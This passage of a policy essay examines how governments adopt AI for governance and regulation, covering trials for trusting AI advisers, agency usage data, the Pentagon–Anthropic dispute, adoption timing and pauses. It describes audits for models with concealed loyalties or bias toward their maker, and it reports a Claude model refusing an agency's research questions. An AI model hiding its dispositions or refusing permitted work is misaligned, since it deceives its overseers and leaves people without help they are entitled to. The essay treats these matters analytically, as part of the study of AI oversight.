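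Washington is also working to keep the lead that makes Shulman's case hard. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the US won't let China rent these chips, it is unlikely to share its best models for inspection. Exchanging test methods may be more realistic. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Common tests would not give either side reason to believe the other's results, but any later joint inspection could build on them.

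### What would convince a sceptical official

An official who doubts an AI adviser could ask for a trial that covers all three grounds for distrust. People she trusts should run the trial on the exact version her agency would use.

The organisers could measure the tool's unintentional errors with the trial on old cases described in the previous section. The tool passes if staff make better decisions with it and still catch most of the deliberately wrong advice.

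To test whether a tool is biased towards its maker, the organisers would prepare pairs of files that differ only in the developer's name, with one file in each pair naming the tool's maker. Suppose the name changes the verdict in 50 of 1,000 pairs. An unbiased tool should favour its maker in about 25 of those. If the tool does so in 40, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 10,000. The organisers could test for flattery by varying what the official says she hopes to hear.

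Checking a tool for hidden loyalty requires testing the auditors as well as the tool. An independent team would prepare 60 models with concealed dispositions and 60 without, and the auditors would have to tell them apart. If the auditors caught all 60, an official could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of similar models. Their results on the other 60 would show how often they raise false alarms. The same auditors would then examine the tool, with full access to its internals.

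For a tool that searches logs, the first two tests may be enough, because staff can confirm what it finds and planted faults would show how much it misses. An official deciding whether to delegate authority to a system would need all three. But the last test would cover only the kinds of concealment the independent team knew how to create, so she would have reason to limit what the system could decide and to repeat the test after major updates.

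Rival states could run the loyalty test on each other by having each side's experts prepare the models for the other's auditors. A state that was behind in AI could take part using its own models and learn how good its auditors were, but it would still need the leading state's permission to examine the model used in the negotiations.

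## What governments have done with AI so far

Governments are already using AI without waiting for trials like these. American agencies report thousands of uses, and the US Transportation Department has planned to have a chatbot draft safety regulations. Most of these uses are ordinary administration, and there is much less evidence of governments using AI to govern AI. In the clearest cases of resistance, governments have resisted limits on what they may do rather than the tools themselves.

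### How much AI agencies use

Vaintrob's April 2025 paper for Forethought gives baseline figures for the *adoption gap*, the difference between the AI that companies use and the AI that government bodies use. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, although it had historically accounted for less than half of federal IT spending.

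*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, draws on the inventories in which US agencies list their uses of AI. For 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase.

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the AI uses. On average, a large agency listed 211, a midsize one 48 and a small one five. This gap matters for AI governance because the bodies responsible for it tend to be small, although an office inside a big department can sometimes use the department's software and contracts.

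These counts do not show whether the adoption gap has narrowed. A chatbot for 50,000 employees and a prototype tested by two people each count as one use, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known had not moved past the pilot stage. Agencies also leave out the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team President Trump set up in 2025. Recruitment gives some reason for pessimism. Federal job listings that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but Brookings found only 160 listings for full-time AI roles between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026.

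In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning uses. Britain, too, had many more experiments than working systems at that stage, but these older figures are shares of public bodies and cannot be compared directly with the American count of uses.

American agencies use AI both to exercise power over people and to serve them. The Justice Department listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, just over half of its total, and the Department of Homeland Security listed 86. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 uses in health care, and half of the Social Security Administration's uses help deliver services and benefits.

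Agencies have been slower to document the risks. They classed 445 of the 2025 uses as "high-impact", which requires them to describe how they test and monitor the system and how people can appeal. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information.

The Trump administration also narrowed the category of high-risk AI. Under Biden it had covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but now it covers only AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Of the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept their high-risk status and 32 lost it, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. Software that ranks threats for FBI agents can now fall outside the category even if it shapes what they investigate, because it may not be the principal basis for any decision.

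### AI used to test AI

Government bodies that test AI models already use AI for some of the work. The British AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, lets one model grade another's answers. The American testing centre has described using an AI tool to search the transcripts of its agent evaluations for cheating. Less is public about the EU AI Office, whose first formal enforcement step was to send developers questions. Its staff could use AI to compare each developer's answers with its earlier statements, but they would still have to decide whether the answers were good enough.

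These tools give a regulator more information about the companies it supervises, so its willingness to use them is only weak evidence that it would accept an AI system that reported to a legislature on the regulator's own decisions.

### Drafting and cutting rules

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, citing internal records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that a complete rule could be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes.

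At a demonstration a month earlier, the presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. He gave it a topic from the audience, and it produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. Another employee said the department had nevertheless used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

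Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people remained to catch mistakes. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one described such claims as marketing.

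In a leaked 2025 presentation, DOGE proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. That summer, it offered the Department of Housing and Urban Development a tool called SweetREX, which would read every housing rule and recommend keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations and staff would make the final decisions.

The instructions gave staff less freedom than this division of work suggests. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a document that made eliminating rules "the default case". Only employees who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. Kentucky's judges also had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation. A housing official who wants to avoid trouble would have a similar incentive to let a deletion stand, even though she has full legal authority to stop it.

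DOGE's estimates suggest that it knew little about the work it wanted to automate. It claimed that lawyers and policy staff needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments and that the SweetREX software would need 2.4 hours. If DOGE meant hours of staff time, that works out to 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks. Underestimating staff time makes the potential savings look smaller, but if DOGE misjudged how long careful reading takes, it may also misjudge whether software has read the comments carefully.

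It is unclear whether the housing department changed any rule because of SweetREX, and the department's AI inventory does not list the tool. *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that the administration planned 702 regulatory rollbacks, on top of 752 it had completed since the previous October. Those totals do not show how many involved AI, and earlier governments repealed rules without it. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described growing concern that agencies using AI will find it harder to explain and defend their decisions.

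Two other governments have made larger promises. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest changes. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI assistant called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, and said it would keep corruption out of government contracts. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

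Diella's title may overstate its authority, since it is unclear from the announcement how often officials overrule the system or whether a losing bidder can get a person to review the result. If the system works as Rama described, it could reduce local officials' discretion and increase the prime minister's control over them, much as China's anti-corruption software does for leaders in Beijing. An AI system that examined Rama's own decisions and reported to parliament would be a better test of whether he accepts checks on himself.

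### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments often depend on companies for their AI. Contractors helped develop 72% of the US government's fully operational AI uses whose developer is known. Suppliers can therefore set conditions on how governments use their software, and in 2026 the US Defense Department rejected some of these conditions.

Anthropic's terms ruled out using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted his department to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He asked Anthropic to remove the limits, and it declined in February, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let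 the department bar contractors from using the company's products in military work. Governments normally reserve that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI 2026) explains that the government broke the law by going beyond its own purchases, telling agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

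A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found this concern reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it.

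The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough to uphold the designation that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of nearly every company that sells AI to a government, so the ruling gives officials wide discretion over which suppliers to exclude.

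Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

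On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's head of research, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and software for managing battles. That would be a much broader ban than the two limits at the centre of the dispute. He also said the military no longer used Claude for war. The same article, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks over the terms collapsed.

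That continued use suggests that the department objected to the limits rather than to Claude's abilities. This fits the prediction that governments welcome tools that extend their power and resist those that constrain it. But the department also has a respectable argument that if a company can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, an elected government has lost control to an unelected supplier. Avoiding that kind of dependence is one of the main reasons for caution about AI in government. The argument supports finding another supplier, but it does less to justify making contractors stop using Claude too.

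Anthropic's restrictions also differ from those in Shulman's proposal for military AI that refuses illegal orders. He wants the rules to rest on broad political agreement, whereas Anthropic wrote its own and applied them to uses that the department considers lawful. A government could reject Anthropic's terms and still accept limits that Congress had set. However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government can now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that sold a law-abiding military AI might face the same designation if it disagreed with the department about what was legal.

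### Outside auditors and international control

Four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move away from the government reviews in the June executive order.

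Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the controls

The third layer could show outsiders how the companies really work, but that depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor has to test. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in stricter rules for her profession, but her question is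 fair, because a company that can choose both its auditor and the test has an obvious reason to prefer an auditor who is easy to satisfy.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The report may show whether the administration intends to add legal requirements to the companies' promises.

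The accord is weak evidence that the government resists being checked, because it places no duties on the government. It is also some evidence against the idea that governments always seek more power, because the administration left most of the checking to the companies. An administration that wanted the greatest possible control over AI companies would have appointed the auditor and demanded to see the results.

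Washington has been more consistent in opposing international control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States still opposed international regulation a year later. Neither its AI dialogue with China nor the planned incident channel lets an outsider inspect American laboratories or overrule an American decision. The United States therefore seems willing to talk and exchange information as long as it controls what it reveals.

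### Slow institutions, blame or power

Slow institutions explain the adoption figures well, even if no one opposes the technology. Small agencies list few uses, most uses remain at an early stage, and the government has advertised few AI jobs since 2025. Agencies must start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so officials have to guess what AI will be able to do long before they buy it. Slowness explains the drafting cases less well, because the Transportation Department moved quickly once its leaders wanted results.

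Brookings also found some support for the blame explanation in interviews with current and former government technologists. Several who had successfully expanded a pilot stressed how much it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. White House orders, under both Biden and Trump, often gave them cover. We would expect this if officials fear the consequences of a failed experiment. But a supportive supervisor may also bring money and staff, and the interviews don't show how much those benefits mattered compared with protection against blame.

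The preference for power explains the Anthropic dispute and the opposition to international control better than slowness does, because in both cases the government acted promptly to keep its freedom of action. The preference also fits SweetREX, which would have helped DOGE impose its aims on another department's staff. It explains less well why agencies use AI to process benefits or treat veterans. It also doesn't explain why three successive administrations have told agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, which journalists and researchers can check.

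The Trump administration's dislike of regulation is a simpler explanation for several of the American cases. The administration would probably have cut rules, opposed an international regulator and trusted companies to choose their own auditors whatever it thought about AI tools. This dislike does not explain the designation of Anthropic, which imposed a heavy restriction on a private company. Still, the cases are not independent tests, because most of them reflect the choices of one president and the people he appointed.

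None of these governments is known to have turned down a working AI tool that would have exposed its own misconduct, which is where the incentive argument predicts the strongest resistance. This may be because such tools are still rare, or because refusals leave no record, since an agency that never starts a pilot has nothing to list in an inventory.

Researchers could learn more by comparing AI tools within the same American departments. Most large departments have both an inspector general, who looks for waste and misconduct within the department, and offices that enforce rules on outsiders. Both use many of the same computer systems and follow many of the same purchasing rules. If slow institutions are the main obstacle, AI tools should take about as long to move from pilot to regular use in both kinds of office. If officials mainly fear blame, both should move faster after a written order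 from the top. If leaders resist being checked, the inspectors' tools should take longer, especially when they need records the department's leaders control.

Suppose 40% of enforcement tools reached regular use within two years but only 20% of inspectors' tools did. The comparison would need about 80 tools of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Agencies would first have to give every use a permanent identification number, which some do not do, and record who receives its results. Researchers would also have to allow for differences in budgets and in how hard the tools were to build.

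The Pentagon's contracts with other AI suppliers could help explain its dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon has accepted similar limits from a supplier that did not criticise it in public, Anthropic's criticism probably mattered more than its limits, as Judge Lin concluded. If the Pentagon has refused such limits from every supplier, the appeals court's account, in which failed negotiations led to the designation, becomes more plausible. Researchers would need the same records from other countries and from the next American president to learn whether the wider pattern is common to governments or specific to this administration.

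## Whether the tools will arrive before they are needed

Whether a tool arrives in time depends on how long it takes to become usable and how long officials have before they must decide. A slow government can still have a good tool in time if the decision is far enough away, but even a fast government can be late if AI advances faster than it does.

### A simple timing model

A governance tool helps with a decision only if three things have happened first. Someone has built a version that can do the job, officials have good reason to trust it, and the agency has adopted it. If these stages follow one another, the tool is on time only when

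months to build + months to test + months to adopt < months until the decision.

Suppose a testing agency wants software to read developers' logs. Developers need 6 months to make it good enough, independent testers need 9 months to run trials like those described earlier, and the agency needs 18 months to get a budget, sign a contract, pass a security review and train staff. The government has to decide in 24 months whether a company may let its most capable model design its successor. If these stages run one after another, they take 33 months, and the tool arrives 9 months too late.

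The agency could instead start procurement now, while others build and test the software. Building and testing take 15 months, procurement takes 18, and the tool is in use at month 18 with six months to spare. The result depends on when procurement starts:

| Procurement starts | Tool in use | Compared with the decision at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 18 | 6 months early |
| When a capable version exists (month 6) | Month 24 | Just in time |
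| When the trials are over (month 15) | Month 33 | 9 months late |

An agency that starts early has to prepare to buy before anyone knows which product will pass the trials, so its contract must let it switch products or cancel. The money spent on preparations may still be wasted. If they cost $2 million and there is a 30% chance that no product passes, the expected waste is $600,000.

The model also shows which delays are worth removing. If the stages run in sequence, even a tool that existed today would not be in use until month 27. If they run in parallel, finishing the software three months sooner would not bring it into use any earlier, because the agency would still be waiting for its own procurement.

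A delay matters less when a tool is for a recurring decision. An agency that reviews ten models a month and gets its tool nine months late will have reviewed 90 models without it, but can use it on the next one. A tool that arrives after a government has signed a treaty or approved an irreversible step is too late to help with that decision.

### When the rules start

Laws set some of the dates by which such tools would be useful to regulators. Since 1 January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety plans and serious incidents of the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for high-risk systems follow on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

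If the agency in the example had started all three stages at once in December 2026, its tool would be in use in June 2028, in time for only the last of these dates. If it had run the stages one after another, they would end in September 2029, after all of the dates. None of these laws has an automatability trigger, so they take effect whether or not AI can help anyone comply or check compliance. But supervision then continues for years, and a regulator that began supervising by hand could still switch to better tools.

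### What a lag costs

The usual measure of how fast AI improves is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of its tasks, mostly by paying people to attempt them. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

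In January, METR (2026) calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

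If an agency's tool runs on a model that is L months old and the horizon doubles every d months, the newest models can do tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the tool's own model can. For a lag of 18 months:

| Horizon doubles every | Newest models' horizon compared with the tool's |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6 times as long |
| 4 months | About 23 times as long |
| 3.6 months | 32 times as long |

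Vaintrob warns in Forethought's paper on the adoption gap that a fixed delay can become a growing gap in capability. If horizons double every four months, an agency that is 18 months behind and has a tool with a one-hour horizon faces models with a horizon of about 23 hours. Eighteen months later, if the delay is unchanged, its tool has a horizon of 23 hours and the newest models have one of about 510. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from 22 hours to nearly 490. A horizon 23 times shorter does not make a tool 23 times worse at its job, because an older model can check some work that it could not have done itself.

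Time horizons also leave out much of what a government needs to know. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the tasks behind its figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with results that software can score. The human times are for someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might be much faster. A 50% horizon also doesn't show how uneven the successes are. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

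The longest time horizons are the least certain. In January METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that models do much worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. The gap is partly because employees know their own code and would finish METR's tasks faster than METR's contractors did. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two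 to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

The factor of 23 is therefore a reasonable guide to how far an old tool may fall behind on computer work with checkable results, such as attacking a practice network, but it is of little use for estimating how far behind an old adviser AI would be on policy questions.

### Why waiting may not help

The same AI progress that brings better tools also brings the models an agency has to control, and it does little to speed up security reviews or budget approvals. An agency that waits for better tools may therefore not have them in place when it needs them.

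METR spent from 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If the officials in the example had based their 24 months on the older pace, and the danger arrived proportionally sooner, they would have about 12 months, but procurement would still take 18.

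| Pace of AI progress | Decision needed | Tool in use at month 18 is |
|---|---|---|
| As before | Month 24 | 6 months early |
| 1.3 times as fast | Month 18.5 | Barely in time |
| Twice as fast | Month 12 | 6 months late |
| Three times as fast | Month 8 | 10 months late |

At double the pace, the software would also be ready in three months rather than six, but that would not help an agency still waiting for a contract.

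How long the faster pace will last is uncertain. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a wide margin of error. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The tool would be equally late today under either explanation, but the cause matters for the future pace. Spending cannot accelerate forever, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make the next acceleration larger. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

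A further concern is that models may become dangerous hackers well before they can help an agency decide what to test for. Developers improve models fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because the model can then practise on a huge scale. It can practise breaking into computers this way, but not judging whether another model is safe. In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

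This is less of a problem for tools whose results can also be checked. Software that looks for weaknesses in a hospital's network should improve along with the software used to attack it, although this helps the hospital only if it can get the defensive software. Waiting is riskiest in the case of AI advisers, because their progress depends on someone finding a way to tell good advice from bad.

### Speeding up the tools

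*Differential AI development* means speeding up risk-reducing uses of AI relative to risk-creating ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could matter if it changes which of two abilities arrives first. For example, if a model that helps people design viruses would arrive in month 24 and a tool that detects engineered viruses in month 26, bringing the tool forward by three months would make it available before the model.

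Advocates of speeding up these tools accept that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades, since companies will build most valuable products soon after they become possible. Extra effort may bring a popular product forward by only weeks or months. But advocates think a tool that few customers would pay for, or that few people have thought of, could arrive many months or even years sooner. Governance tools often fit that description because their main buyers are a few small agencies.

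One way to develop such tools sooner is to create the scores that judgement tasks lack. A foundation could pay experts to grade a thousand old safety cases, noting which evidence was missing from each, and developers could then train and compare models on the graded cases. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest building software around existing models to improve them at a particular job. The next generation of models may make that software obsolete, but it could still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical few months. Datasets and tests are likely to stay useful for longer.

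The main objection is that work on useful AI speeds up AI in general, including the dangerous kind. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that this depends on the tool. A negotiation tool, which is far from the core of AI research, might speed AI up by attracting some investment to the field, but it would also slow AI down by occupying talented people who could have worked on more capable models. The net effect would probably be very small, according to the paper. A tool that automates safety research is different, because the same methods could automate research on making models more capable.

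In the virus example, a speed-up of three months would have the following results:

- If the work does not affect AI progress in general, the tool arrives in month 23 and the danger in month 24.
- If it brings the danger forward by half a month, the tool is still first, but by only two weeks.
- If it brings the danger forward by two months, the tool arrives in month 23 and the danger in month 22. The order has not changed, and everyone has lost two months to prepare in other ways.

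Forethought's answer is convincing for negotiation, forecasting and log-reading tools. For automated safety research, funders still have to weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later, and nobody can measure either very well.

Forethought also explains why it would rather speed up good uses than slow down bad ones. A group can build a forecasting tool on its own, but to stop a dangerous product it has to stop everyone from building it. If it talks one investor out of the product, another may step in. Speeding up good uses also makes fewer enemies. These are good reasons for a small organisation, but they apply much less to a government, which can slow things down by law.

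### Shortening adoption

Adoption is the longest stage for an agency that would otherwise wait for a finished, tested product, so shortening it could save the most time. The barriers described earlier apply here, including old computers and officials who fear blame. The lead time for an American agency's budget alone is about as long as the 18 months in the example.

Vaintrob thinks slow adoption now makes rushed adoption later more likely. After a disaster or a sudden change of priorities, an agency that had avoided AI for years might have to install it within weeks, with little time to test the software or build its own. She expects the models to be more capable by then, and therefore more dangerous when they fail. Officials under pressure also tend to drop burdensome safeguards first, so she favours a few strong ones that are easy to apply. She admits that gradual adoption could make officials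 complacent and eager to automate more than they can safely manage.

She proposes that people outside government prepare for the rush. AI experts could form emergency teams that agencies could borrow at short notice under an existing law on temporary staff transfers. Others could build monitoring and testing tools in advance to meet agencies' needs, train officials, and keep testing commercial products so that agencies buying in a hurry would know which to avoid.

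A sceptic could reply that a tool built outside government would still need the government's approval. Suppose the 18 months consist of 6 for the budget and contract, 9 for security and legal approval, and 3 for training. An emergency team with a finished tool and its own funding could remove the first 6 months and perhaps the last 3. The agency would still wait 9 months before it could use the tool on a developer's confidential logs. Officials could waive the approval in a crisis, but that would be the kind of shortcut Vaintrob warns about.

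The reply is strong against a plan that only builds tools and assembles experts, but weaker if the government does the approval work in advance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, observes that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters cannot easily use the best models available to everyone else. They propose that governments revise the restrictions behind this, agree confidentiality terms for future models with the main developers, and start training staff now. An agency could approve a secure system once, then spend a few weeks testing each new model it loads into that system instead of repeating the whole nine-month review.

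That would not help if leaders refused the approval because they did not want the tool. For that case, and for governments that never catch up, Vaintrob would build substitutes, including independent auditors who could work without federal support and institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands. These bodies could warn the public but could not order an American company to hand over its logs.

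### Delaying the danger

A pause in AI development could also give people time to build the tools. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought a pause would be worth much more later. He expects AI progress to become extremely fast once AI can automate AI research. At that point, having two years rather than two months to make a new system safe could make an enormous difference.

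A pause of fixed length adds proportionally more preparation time when less time remains, which supports his argument. If the world has 24 months to prepare for a dangerous system, a six-month pause increases that by a quarter, to 30 months. If progress has become so fast that only two months remain, the same pause quadruples the time, to eight months. He also expects more political support for a pause once AI's abilities are plainly dangerous.

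An early pause could make a later one harder. He argues that if only the most worried companies or countries pause, the least worried will gain ground. The leaders would then have a smaller lead, and so less time to be cautious at the critical moment. He would feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, and he thinks the best outcome might be an international deal that controls the pace of AI development when AI is close to automating it.

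Some people believe that moment is near. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and possibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Naam's figures are a reason to doubt this, since an agent that is reliable only on quarter-hour tasks is far from able to run a laboratory. If Todd is right, though, Shulman's argument against an early pause is becoming a reason to pause.

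His approach depends on people recognising the right moment, but companies use models internally before they release them, so outsiders see the newest abilities late. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models that were not yet public. To carry out a pause, governments would also have to define what must stop and check that it has stopped, and negotiating those terms could take longer than the pause itself.

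*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories say the world lacks these tools today, but they do not ask for an immediate pause. Developing the tools without pausing yet fits Shulman's view, because it would keep the option of a later pause without using it now. Delaying the danger should make time to develop such tools, but the delay itself depends partly on the same kinds of tools, so those for monitoring and verification would have to come first.

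On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic has since postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, so the real delay is shorter than six weeks. Even the full six weeks would cover only a sixth of the nine-month shortfall in the example.

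Amodei also wants Congress to slow the use of AI to improve AI. According to UA.News' Chinese edition, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, with limited exceptions for safety and compliance work. The regulator could extend the wait. If four such models separate today's AI from a dangerous one, the waits would add at most 8 to 12 months, and less in practice because developers could keep working with older models. The agency that started procurement immediately was six months late at double the old pace, so the waits could give it enough time to get its tools.

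The essay also describes a 14-day period after training in which a company could use a new model for safety and protection work but not to make AI more capable. This rule would be a form of differential AI development. An ordinary pause might delay safety tools along with dangerous capabilities, while this one would let safety researchers use the best model first. Two weeks is a short time for research, but an AI system could test a great many safety measures in that time.

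OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to prove that it had safeguards for one level before moving to the next, starting with proof that people can monitor what the model does. The pace of AI development would then depend on the safeguards, so the tools could not be late in the same way. But the proposal leaves out what governments would do and what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

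Voluntary promises may not hold for long. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and President Trump has been sceptical. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law would remove that problem, although Anthropic's critics suspect the company of seeking rules that would hold back its rivals.

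### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the objection that if future AI will be far better at solving problems, people should concentrate on making it safe and leave most other problems to it. Other preparations would be pointless if an AI seized control, and an AI that did what people wanted could prepare much better than they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, it makes little sense to spend heavily on searching for new drugs by hand if AI is about to do it much faster.

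They give several reasons why other work cannot wait.

- Some problems arrive early. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. More advanced AI could not then restore the balance, because that group would control it.
- Some opportunities close. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may affect how many they build later.
- Some work takes years however clever the advice is. People have to negotiate treaties, build institutions and learn new subjects, and elected leaders usually serve for years.
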